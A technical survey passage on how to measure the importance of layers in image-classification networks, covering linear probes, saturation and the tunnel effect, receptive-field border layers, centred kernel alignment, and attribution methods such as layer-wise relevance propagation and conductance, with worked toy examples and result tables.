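In this section, a layer's relevance is how much easier the class is to predict from the layer's output than from its input. How much of its input a layer keeps does not determine how easy the class is to predict from its output.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio measure readability with linear probes, which are small classifiers attached to the layers of a trained network. The method has four steps:

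1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Run labelled images through the network and record the output h of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the class from h. Only W and b change.
4. Measure the classifier's error on new images, then repeat the procedure for the next layer.

The drop in probe error from one layer to the next measures how much easier the later layer makes it to read the class. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because they measure the network without affecting it. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

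They probed a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet after each of its 16 blocks.

| Stage | Channels | Probe error after each block | Fall over the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 94%, 89%, 88% | 11 points |
| 2 | 512 | 87%, 82%, 79%, 76% | 12 points |
| 3 | 1,024 | 77%, 69%, 67%, 62%, 57%, 51% | 25 points |
| 4 | 2,048 | 41%, 39%, 31% | 20 points |

The probe error was 99% on the image itself and fell at 15 of the 16 blocks. Training does not require this steady improvement, since the training loss depends only on the final output.

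The first blocks of stages 2 and 3 barely changed how readable the class was (1 point and −1 point). Both are downsampling blocks, and removing such blocks did more damage than removing others in the ResNets that Veit and colleagues tested. A network can therefore depend on a block that does not make the class more readable.

Probe error can fall from layer to layer even in an untrained network. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, it fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before training, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. To find out what a layer has learned, one would have to compare its drop in error with that of the same layer in an untrained network.

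Probes can also reveal unused layers. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 fully connected layers, too deep to train normally, and added a skip connection around the first half. The network then trained successfully, but the probes found no useful signal in the first half, even though its weights were not zero.

### How readability can rise while information falls

In the previous section, two ReLU units made |x| readable to a linear predictor without losing any information. If the next layer adds their outputs, the sum is |x|, which discards the sign. Suppose the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 are equally likely, and the class is "outer" for −2 and 2 and "inner" for −1 and 1. A threshold on x classifies at most three of the four inputs correctly, while a threshold of 1.5 on the sum classifies all four correctly, even though the information about the input has fallen from 2 bits to 1.

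A convolution is linear, so a linear probe placed after it is still a linear function of the convolution's input. With unlimited training images, that probe could do no better than one placed before the convolution, and all improvement would appear at nonlinear steps such as the ReLU. The convolutions still contribute, because they determine which values the ReLUs set to zero. An improvement on a probe curve therefore comes from a sequence of steps, even if it appears only at the last one.

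The toy network shows that a layer can affect the output without making the class easier to read. If the task is to decide whether x is at least 1, a threshold on the raw input is always right, and so is a threshold after either block. Both blocks therefore score zero, yet skipping block 1 lowers the output at x = 1 from 4 to 1.

### How the probe and the pooling shape the curve

A more powerful probe flattens the curve. At the extreme, a probe on the pixels could be a copy of the whole network, which would leave nothing for the layers to improve. A probe curve, like the usable information defined in the previous section, therefore depends on the type of probe as well as the layer.

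A probe can also have too many inputs. The early layers of Inception-v3 output so many values that a single probe would take up gigabytes and could memorize its training images. Alain and Bengio therefore gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen values from its layer. This was about a quarter of the output at the smallest layers but only 0.2% at a layer with 426,320 values, so the comparison between layers was uneven.

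The ResNet-50 probes instead used each channel's average over all positions. A probe on the image therefore received only its average red, green and blue, which helps explain the 99% error. In *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters by shrinking a ResNet-18's feature maps to 1–7 pixels per side before training the probes. Stronger shrinking lowered probe accuracy, especially in early layers, because their values vary more between positions. Averaging over the whole map therefore exaggerates how much accuracy improves from early to late layers. They settled on 4×4 maps as a compromise between accuracy and computing resources.

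### Saturation and tail patterns

Training probes for every layer can take longer than training the network. Richter and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, saturation, which a program can compute during training. They treat each position in a feature map as a separate sample and find the principal directions in which the channels vary. Saturation is

s = k/w

where k is the number of directions needed to explain 99% of the variance and w is the number of channels. A layer with 512 channels that needs 64 directions has a saturation of 12.5%.

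Richter and colleagues tested whether the network uses these directions by removing all the others from every hidden layer and measuring accuracy again. In 26 VGG-13 networks trained on CIFAR-10, keeping 99.6% of the variance made no detectable difference. Keeping 99.9% raised accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, which suggests that some of the discarded directions carried only noise. At 99%, the threshold in the definition of saturation, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, so saturation doesn't count some directions that contribute to accuracy. Keeping randomly chosen directions preserved less accuracy than keeping the same number of principal directions.

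Probe accuracy often stays flat across layers with low saturation, although saturation does not measure readability directly. Richter and colleagues define a tail as at least three consecutive layers whose average saturation is at least 50% below that of the rest of the network. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the tail begins at the eighth convolution, and probe accuracy hardly improves from there on.

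Removing the tail of a VGG-19 and retraining what remained cut the number of weights from 20.2 million to 2.4 million and raised accuracy from 86.63% to 89.35%. Both accuracies are low for this task (the VGG-16 of Cruciata and colleagues reached 93.12%), so the shorter network may have done better partly because it was easier to train in 30 epochs.

Unlike probes, saturation can also mislead because it depends on a layer's width. Doubling a layer's filters can halve its saturation without changing what the layer contributes. Richter and colleagues warn that very wide productive layers can hide a tail, because the productive layers' saturation then drops to the tail's level.

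### Calculating the receptive field

Which layers improve probe accuracy depends on the size of the image. Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021), in *Size Matters*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images at their original 32×32 pixels and on enlarged copies, which contain no extra detail. The network's accuracy was 84.64% at 32 pixels, 92.79% at 224 and 86.77% at 1,024. At 32 pixels, probe accuracy rose mostly in the first two thirds of the layers, while at 1,024 pixels it rose little in the first half.

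The size of the object seems to be what matters. Placing the original small images on a black canvas of 160×160 pixels did not remove the tail, but enlarging the images to fill the canvas greatly changed how the progress was distributed over the layers.

The receptive field explains why size has this effect. Neighbouring values in a layer's input are some distance apart in the original image, and this distance is the product of all earlier strides. A kernel of width k covers k neighbouring values and therefore k − 1 gaps between them. So the receptive field grows by k − 1 times the distance:

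rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + (kₗ − 1) × g₁ × g₂ × … × gₗ₋₁

Here rₗ is the width of the receptive field after layer l, gᵢ is the stride of layer i, and r₀ = 1. (*Size Matters* prints kₗ − 2 by mistake, which would give a first 3×3 convolution a receptive field of 2 pixels.) For VGG-16, whose pooling layers have a width and stride of 2, the formula gives:

| Layer | Kernel width | Distance between input values (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
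|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Pooling | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| Convolution 6 | 3 | 4 | 32 |
| Convolution 7 | 3 | 4 | 40 |
| Pooling | 2 | 4 | 44 |
| Convolution 8 | 3 | 8 | 60 |

*Should You Go Deeper?* (Richter, Schöning and colleagues, 2021) defines the border layer as the first layer whose input has a receptive field larger than the image. For 32×32 images, this is convolution 8, where the tail of VGG-16 begins. From this layer on, a unit near the centre already receives information from the whole image, so another convolution cannot add new pixels.

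Units near the edge of a feature map cover less of the image, because much of their receptive field lies outside it. In *Size Matters*, Richter and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position in VGG-16's feature maps. At convolution 8, the central positions already predicted the class about as well as the complete network, while those at the edges did worse. The later layers changed the signal by evening out this difference, but they improved predictions from the best positions only a little.

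### Where the border layer predicts correctly

Richter and colleagues compared the border layer with the probe curves of four VGG networks of 11 to 19 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. In each network, probe accuracy rose up to the border and then levelled off. The same happened with TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, at the same image size. The pattern also held for a VGG-19 with wider, spread-out kernels and for a ResNet-18 without its skip connections. They presented these results as plotted curves, without a statistical test of how closely the border matches the point where accuracy levels off.

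In a network with several paths, one layer can receive information from receptive fields of different sizes. Richter and colleagues built two such networks from blocks that add the outputs of a small-kernel path and a large-kernel path. They calculated one border from the largest receptive field reaching each layer and another from the smallest. The class kept becoming more readable past the first border, even though the largest receptive field already covered the whole image there, and stopped improving at the second.

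Skip connections carry small receptive fields deep into a ResNet. In the ImageNet version of ResNet-18, the first convolution and pooling layer produce a receptive field of 11 pixels, and the skip connections never widen it because their projections use 1×1 kernels. For 32×32 images, the formula puts the border at the fifth of the 17 main convolutions if the network has no skip connections. If we follow the smallest receptive field instead, the border moves to the thirteenth, which fits the finding that about two thirds of the layers made progress. Past the border, probes inside some branches do much worse than probes before those branches, which suggests that the signal mostly bypasses them.

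The rule is useful for design because it requires no training. Replacing the border layer and everything after it with a simple classifier, then training from scratch, improved average accuracy in all the VGG, ResNet and multipath networks tested. Another option is to make the receptive field grow more slowly. Removing the first two downsampling steps of ResNet-18 raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.61% to 91.95%, but required 14 times as much computation per image.

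### The tunnel effect

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar division in deep networks. The early layers, called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable, and the later layers, called the tunnel, compress the result and add little accuracy. The tunnel begins at the layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% under a stricter definition. The table shows where it begins. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but adds downscaled ImageNet photographs.

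| Network | Dataset | 95% threshold | 98% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

The VGG-19 results agree well with the receptive field rule, which places the border at convolution 8 for images of this size. But receptive fields cannot be the whole explanation, because the probes on fully connected networks improved until the fourth or fifth layer, even though every unit in such a network has access to the whole image from the first. The number of classes also matters. In one set of experiments, VGG-19 needed 6 layers for three CIFAR-10 classes, 7 for all ten and 9 for CIFAR-100. The number of training images had no such effect, and making fully connected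 networks deeper lengthened only the tunnel.

Masarczyk and colleagues measured compression by numerical rank, the number of directions at least a thousandth as strong as the strongest one. In the tunnels of the fully connected and VGG networks, the rank fell to roughly the number of classes. Images of the same class moved closer together and the centres of different classes moved apart. This resembles neural collapse, in which the last layer of a trained classifier gives nearly the same output for every image of a class.

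This compression is harmless for the classes the network was trained on, but it can remove details that distinguish other classes. To test this, researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then trained probes to recognize ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, accuracy on these unfamiliar classes peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then declined. The decline was smallest for STL-10, a dataset that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

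A trained network can depend on its tunnel even though the probe curve is flat there. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel layers of a trained VGG-19 to their initial weights, its performance fell significantly, although training had changed these weights much less than the extractor's. They also trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch, and those with at least as many layers as the full network's extractor performed about as well as the full network, so the task itself does not require a tunnel.

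### When tunnels form

The early experiments used small images and few classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks under varied conditions and fitted 8,604 probes. They measured a tunnel's effect by how much accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset drops from the best layer to the last layer before the classifier. If accuracy drops from 60% to 45%, the network retains 75% of its best accuracy.

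On average across eight unfamiliar datasets, 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels, retaining less than 80%. Another 13 had medium tunnels, 8 had weak ones and 4 had practically none. Training on more classes weakened tunnels the most. Each paired comparison below changed one feature, but the results for the two VGG pairs also differ between sets of experiments.

| Change | Performance retained before | Performance retained after |
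|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips to the training images | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Removing the first two pooling layers from VGG networks (32×32 images) | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| Deepening a VGG network from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |

Larger images also helped, though the effect was small by this measure. The results for pooling and image size fit the receptive field rule, since both changes make the receptive field cover the whole image only at a later layer. Harun and colleagues did not test this explanation. Of eight widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet, most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had weak ones.

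Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Combining the first extractor with the second tunnel left accuracy on the first task almost unchanged, at 92.5% instead of 92.0%, which suggested that tunnels learn nothing specific to a task. Harun and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 64.0% to 37.6% with 32×32 images and from 74.4% to 54.3% with 224×224 images, so the later layers of this network had learned something specific to their task.

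The size of the logits at the start of training also matters. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Unpacking Softmax*, for example by dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax. If the logits start out small, training has to enlarge them, which it does by strengthening a few directions in many layers at once. The other directions become relatively weak, and the rank collapses.

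In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 with ordinary logits, probes needed all the layers to reach 99% of the final accuracy. With small initial logits they needed only 68%, but the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data from the best layer to the last grew from 16% to 51%. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the same change reduced the share of layers needed from 100% to 78% and increased the drop from 5% to 22%. The same architecture can therefore have a long tunnel (the layers after probes reach 99%) or none, so kernels, strides and image size alone are not enough to predict the tunnel's length.

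These results also show how much the threshold matters. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has no tunnel at a 99% threshold, but at 95% its tunnel started at layer 13 of 18 in the 2023 experiments.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained probes on the original training images and tested them on images of the same classes under different conditions. They used some images from the new conditions to choose the best layer. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, a probe on the last layer before the classifier was 56.0% accurate for the group that the classifier handled worst, while a probe on an earlier layer was 82.0% accurate. On four altered versions of ImageNet, the average gain from using an earlier layer was at most about 2 points. These results, like those for Harun and colleagues' pretrained networks, suggest that probing the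 last layer instead of an earlier one lowers accuracy much less after training on a large, varied dataset.

*Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) presents a method that uses signs of a tunnel to shrink a network during training. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that the best layer to probe in pretrained transformers moves earlier as the new data become less like the training data.

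### Centred kernel alignment

Another way to find layers that do little is to compare each layer's output with its input. The two usually have different numbers of channels, so we cannot subtract one from the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead compares the similarities between images in the layer's input with those in its output. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes CKA as a leading choice for analysing intermediate layers.

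Let X be a matrix with one row per image and one column per input value, and let Y be the same for the layer's output. After subtracting each column's mean, compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which hold a similarity score for every pair of images. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The result lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − CKA can serve as a measure of how much the layer changes its input. In a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers, Masarczyk and colleagues found large changes in the early layers and high similarity throughout the tunnel.

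When each image is represented by a single number, CKA is the squared correlation. Block 1 of the toy network triples the inputs 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so its CKA is exactly 1. Block 2 turns the resulting 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 into 0, 1.5, 4 and 7, and its CKA is 0.98. By this measure block 1 does nothing and block 2 does a little, but skipping the blocks at x = 1 showed that block 1 had the larger effect.

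This happens because CKA ignores some changes by design. *POUR* (2025) proves that the score stays at 1 when all the features are rotated or rescaled by the same factor. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that a high score therefore does not show that a layer passes its input on unchanged. If the layer were removed, later layers would receive a rescaled or rotated signal and might not work properly with it.

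Like recoverability, CKA gives most weight to directions with high variance. In the earlier example of two independent directions with variances of 100 and 1, a layer that passes on only the first has a CKA of 0.99995, even if only the second distinguished two classes.

The score can also fall when little of importance has changed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that stretching the distances between images can change CKA even if the order of those distances, and so each image's nearest neighbours, stays the same. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, researchers have altered the outputs of several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, while hardly affecting what the network does. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that the scores have no intuitive meaning. We cannot tell from a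 CKA of 0.9 how much accuracy the network would lose without the layer.

### From readable to used

A probe shows that a classifier could predict the class from a layer's activations, but the rest of the network may use that information differently or not at all. Suppose two units in a layer both indicate the class, and the next layer gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. Removing the second unit would not change the network's predictions, even though a probe on that unit would always be correct.

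*Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (2015) argues that whether a brain signal helps to predict a response doesn't establish whether it causes the response. The argument applies equally to networks. If signal A causes signal B and B causes the response, A adds nothing to a prediction that already uses B, even though A is a cause. If a hidden factor drives both a signal and the response, the signal helps to predict the response without causing it.

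Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. These networks divide an image into patches and take their answer from a separate summary vector. The paper reports that, in the middle layers, the vectors for patches containing objects influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count from these vectors accurately, but the vectors no longer influenced the answer.

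A sequential convolutional network has fewer places where unused information can collect, because each layer's whole output goes to the next layer. Some directions in that output can still have no effect on the next layer because of its weights.

Testing whether a network uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention. One can remove the direction the probe uses from the layer's output, run the remaining layers, and compare the damage to the predictions with the damage from removing random directions. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) applied this test to a network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes could read many features of the puzzles, but the directions they used were no more causally important than random ones.

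For convolutional networks, the closest equivalent is an experiment by Richter and colleagues that kept only the principal directions of each VGG layer. Accuracy stayed higher than when they kept random directions, so the network does depend on the directions that saturation counts. But they chose those directions by variance, without using the class labels, so the experiment doesn't show that VGG uses the directions a class probe would find.

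## Dividing a prediction among the units of each layer

Attribution methods divide a single prediction among the units of a network. Each unit gets a share of the logit, positive if the unit raised the logit and negative if it lowered it. The layers of a sequential network cannot be ranked by adding up each layer's shares, because the whole prediction passes through every layer. The shares can show which units within a layer contribute most to the prediction and, in a residual network, how much of the prediction passes through each branch.

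### The basic rule of relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the logit and passes it back one layer at a time. Suppose unit i has activation aᵢ and a weight wᵢⱼ to unit j in the next layer. Before its ReLU, unit j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where bⱼ is its bias. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule passes back to unit i

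Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

and unit i adds up what it receives from all the units of the next layer.

For example, two units with activations 1 and 2 and weights 3 and 1 contribute 3 and 2 to a score of 5, so the rule gives them relevances of 3 and 2. The second unit is twice as active but gets less relevance because its weight is a third as large. With a bias of 1, the score would be 6 and the units would still get 3 and 2. The remaining 1 goes to the bias and is missing from the layer's total unless the researcher spreads it over the units.

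In a ReLU network, this rule amounts to multiplying each unit's activation by its gradient. An active unit's zⱼ equals its activation aⱼ. If Rⱼ is aⱼ times the gradient gⱼ of the logit with respect to unit j, then aⱼ cancels out, and unit i receives aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ, which is its activation times its gradient. At the output, the relevance is the logit and the gradient is 1, so the same is true in every layer back to the pixels. Montavon and colleagues note that in ReLU networks without biases, these products add up exactly to the output.

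### Other rules, other shares

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. Suppose the activations are still 1 and 2 but the weights are 3 and −1.4. The inputs to unit j are then 3 and −2.8, which sum to only 0.2. Unit j can still have a relevance of 5 if later layers give its small activation a large weight. The table shows how four rules divide this relevance of 5.

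| Rule | First unit | Second unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 75 | −70 | 5 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 0.3 | 30 | −28 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2 and β = 1 | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Positive-only (α = 1 and β = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The epsilon rule adds a constant to zⱼ, with the same sign as zⱼ, to keep the denominator away from zero. This shrinks the shares but loses some of the relevance (here 3 of the 5). The alpha-beta rule divides αRⱼ among the positive inputs and −βRⱼ among the negative ones, where α − β = 1. The positive-only rule ignores negative inputs. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 worked well for CaffeNet, a network much like AlexNet, while the positive-only rule was more stable for the deeper GoogLeNet. However, the positive-only rule can make the result insensitive to the weights of later layers, a problem the next section examines.

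Three of these rules conserve the total, yet the second unit's share ranges from −70 to 0. Bach and colleagues stress that conservation does not determine a unique division or guarantee a meaningful one. Their counterexample divides a score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the prediction, even for inputs whose contributions had the opposite sign.

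Montavon and colleagues give the positive-only rule a firmer basis. Suppose unit j's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, and its bias is zero or negative. We can then reduce all the inputs with positive weights by the same percentage until unit j's activation reaches zero. Unit j's relevance changes linearly over this range, so the relevance it loses is exactly the sum of each input's change times the slope of the relevance with respect to that input. Each of these inputs contributes an amount proportional to aᵢwᵢⱼ, as in the positive-only rule. Below the top layer, the multiplier varies slightly with the activations, so the argument is only approximate.

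Pooling and normalization need their own conventions. Suppose a max-pooling window contains activations of 1 and 3, and its output has a relevance of 8. Bach and colleagues give all 8 to the larger activation, while Montavon and colleagues recommend a proportional split of 2 and 6. For batch normalization, a common choice is to pass the relevance through unchanged, although the shift β acts as a bias. Montavon and colleagues advise training networks with zero or negative biases, but this doesn't help with a network that is already trained. They also found that LRP tends to spread relevance over too many units in fully connected layers. If relevance looks more diffuse in VGG's fully connected layers than in its convolutional layers, LRP may be part of the reason.

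### Adding up gradients from a baseline

The gradient at the image itself can miss a unit's contribution. Suppose a unit outputs y = 2x and the next layer outputs the smaller of y and 1. At x = 1 the output is 1, but the gradient is zero because the output stops rising once x reaches 0.5. Activation times gradient therefore assigns the unit no contribution, although the whole output comes through it.

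Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoids this by starting from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and gradually turning it into the actual image x. The share of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output. In words, the share is the change in the pixel times the average gradient along the way. The small changes in output along the path add up to the whole change, so the shares sum to F(x) − F(x′). This property is completeness.

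Completeness does not require a straight path, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out, but each input's share depends on the path. Take F = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both inputs going from 0 to 1. If they rise together, each gets 0.5. If x₁ rises first, it gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. The argument for the straight path, which Integrated Gradients uses, is based on a list of properties that an attribution method should have. The original claim was that these properties allow only Integrated Gradients. Other researchers found counterexamples, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that several stronger lists each allow only Integrated Gradients.

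### From pixels to hidden units

Dhamdhere and colleagues extended Integrated Gradients to hidden units by using the chain rule to split each pixel's gradient into parts, one for each unit in a layer. The conductance of a hidden unit y is

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

which counts only the influence that passes through y. The formula looks expensive, since it sums over every pixel, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their comparison with ablation to 100 images because their implementation did not scale.

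Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form. Each pixel changes at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ′, so the sum over pixels of (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(∂y/∂xᵢ) is just dy/dα, the rate at which the unit itself changes. Therefore

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(dy/dα) dα

This is Integrated Gradients with the hidden layer in place of the image. Although the image changes at a constant rate, the hidden units usually do not, so their path is usually curved. A program can approximate the integral by changing the image in small steps, multiplying each unit's change at every step by its gradient, and adding the results.

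For the toy network with baseline 0 and input 1, three steps give the exact answer:

| x | Output of branch 1 | Its gradient | Added to its share | Output of branch 2 | Its gradient | Added to its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | | 0 | | |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **2.67** | | | **1** |

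The gradient for branch 1 doubles when x passes 2/3, because block 2 then switches on and adds a second copy of any further increase. Activation times gradient uses only the final gradient, so it gives branch 1 a share of 2 × 2 = 4 and branch 2 a share of 1 × 1 = 1. Branch 1 is thus credited with the entire output, as if block 2 had been on from the start.

The shares also depend on the baseline. If we start from x = 0.5, the output rises by 2.5 instead of 4. Branch 1 still gets 67% of the total, but branch 2's share grows from 25% to 40%, because most of the range in which it was off is now excluded.

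### Testing conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with a unit's activation, its activation times its gradient, and its internal influence. Internal influence averages the unit's gradient along the path but leaves out how much the unit itself changes, so it can have the wrong sign. For example, if a unit computes −x and passes it straight to the network's output, then at x = 1 the unit lowers that output by 1, but its internal influence is +1.

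They first checked whether each measure predicts the effect of ablation. For 100 ImageNet images, they switched off the ten filters ranked highest by each measure in a GoogLeNet classifier, one at a time, and recorded the fall in the top logit. They ran a similar check on a convolutional network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Next, they used each measure to pick a few filters for telling five ImageNet classes apart, and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. The accuracies below combine four such sets of classes.

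| Measure | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, reviews | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |

Activation times gradient agreed best with ablation. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this an artifact, because removing one filter at a time is close to measuring a gradient. Their explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the test as support for conductance. If close agreement with ablation doesn't show that a measure is good, then conductance's score of 0.79 is mainly evidence against internal influence and raw activation.

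The classifier results favor conductance more clearly, especially with only five filters. However, each set had only about 100 test images, and the original network doesn't necessarily rely on a filter that helps distinguish classes.

Removing filters in order of conductance changed the network's prediction after 3.7 removals on average. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and none needed more than 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five images. Dhamdhere and colleagues did not report this test for activation times gradient, the strongest competitor.

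In the review network, many filters influenced each prediction, and most pushed consistently toward either positive or negative sentiment. Raw activations could not have shown the direction, because a ReLU's output is never negative, even when it pushes the prediction toward negative sentiment.

### Why every layer gets the same total

A cut is a set of units that every path from input to output crosses exactly once. All the information that reaches the output must pass through the cut, so we can write the output as F(x) = G(h), where h stands for the values of the units in the cut. Adding up their conductances gives

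Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂hⱼ)(dhⱼ/dα) dα = ∫₀¹ (dF/dα) dα = F(x) − F(x′)

The first step uses the chain rule, and the second adds up the changes in F along the path. The total depends on the image and the baseline but not on the choice of cut. Each full layer of a sequential network is a cut, so the total is the same for every layer and cannot be used to rank them.

The toy network has five cuts:

| Cut | Conductance | Activation × gradient |
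|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 | 6 |
| Skip connection and branch of block 1 | 1.33 + 2.67 = 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Output of block 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Skip connection and branch of block 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Output of block 2 | 4 | 4 |

Activation times gradient gives different totals at different cuts, but this does not make it better for ranking them. The total falls from 6 to 4 because block 2 has a bias of −2, which gets no share. In a ReLU network, ranking layers by these totals would only show where the biases enter. Differences in LRP totals between layers likewise come from leakage through biases or the epsilon term.

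LRP is designed to keep the total relevance equal across layers, so researchers compare the totals to check that an implementation works. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) added up the relevance in a ResNet-50 at the input, before the first block and before the last block. For all 100 ImageNet images tested, the three sums matched the predicted probability that LRP started from.

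Ablating a complete cut gives the same result. If we set all its units to their baseline values, the later layers compute the baseline output, so the score falls by F(x) − F(x′) whichever cut we choose. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the shares and the effect of ablation no longer match when only some of the units change.

They tested this on a network for handwritten digits by resetting the 10% of units in a layer that were furthest from their baseline values, then comparing the change in score with the sum of those units' shares. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 256 for conductance and 146 for DeepLIFT, a faster method that also satisfies completeness. Multiplying each unit's gradient by its distance from the baseline gave an error of 255. Completeness guarantees that the shares add up to the right total for the whole layer, but in this test conductance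 predicted the effect of resetting some of the units no better than the simple product did.

Layers with the same total can divide it very differently among their units. Four units might have shares of 1, 1, 1 and 1, or of 10, −6, 0 and 0. Both sets add up to 4, but the second total comes from two units with large opposing effects. The layers' shares can also fall in different parts of the image.

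The sum of absolute shares is 4 in the first case and 16 in the second, but a ranking of layers by this sum would depend on what counts as a unit. If a channel contributes 5 at one position and −5 at another, the sum is 10 when we count the positions separately and 0 when we count the channel as a whole. We return to turning attributions into layer rankings in the section on whether the measures agree.

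### Branches and skip connections

The skip connection carries part of the signal around a residual branch, so the branch alone is not a cut. Branches can therefore have different totals, which makes them more promising to rank. In the toy network, branch 1 gets 2.67 and branch 2 gets 1.

Like the ablation effects of the two blocks, these shares overlap. The part of the signal that passes through both branches, 0.67 of the output of 4, counts toward both shares. Another part, equal to 1, follows both skip connections and counts toward neither. The shares therefore add up to 3.67, which is close to the full output only by coincidence.

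The layers' shares can also add up to more than 100% of the prediction. Suppose each of three residual blocks has a branch that copies the block's input, and the block adds the copy to the input, so that an input of 1 becomes 2, then 4, then 8. The first branch outputs 1, which the later blocks multiply by 4. The second outputs 2, which the last block doubles, and the third outputs 4. Each branch therefore contributes half of the final 8, and the three shares total 150%. Dividing the overlap properly requires following paths through several blocks, which a later section covers.

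Overlap and bypassing also occur in vision transformers, which have skip connections. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* notes that this makes contributions measured inside a transformer block incomplete. Removing all the attention heads in one block, or its whole fully connected part, lowered performance by only about 10%.

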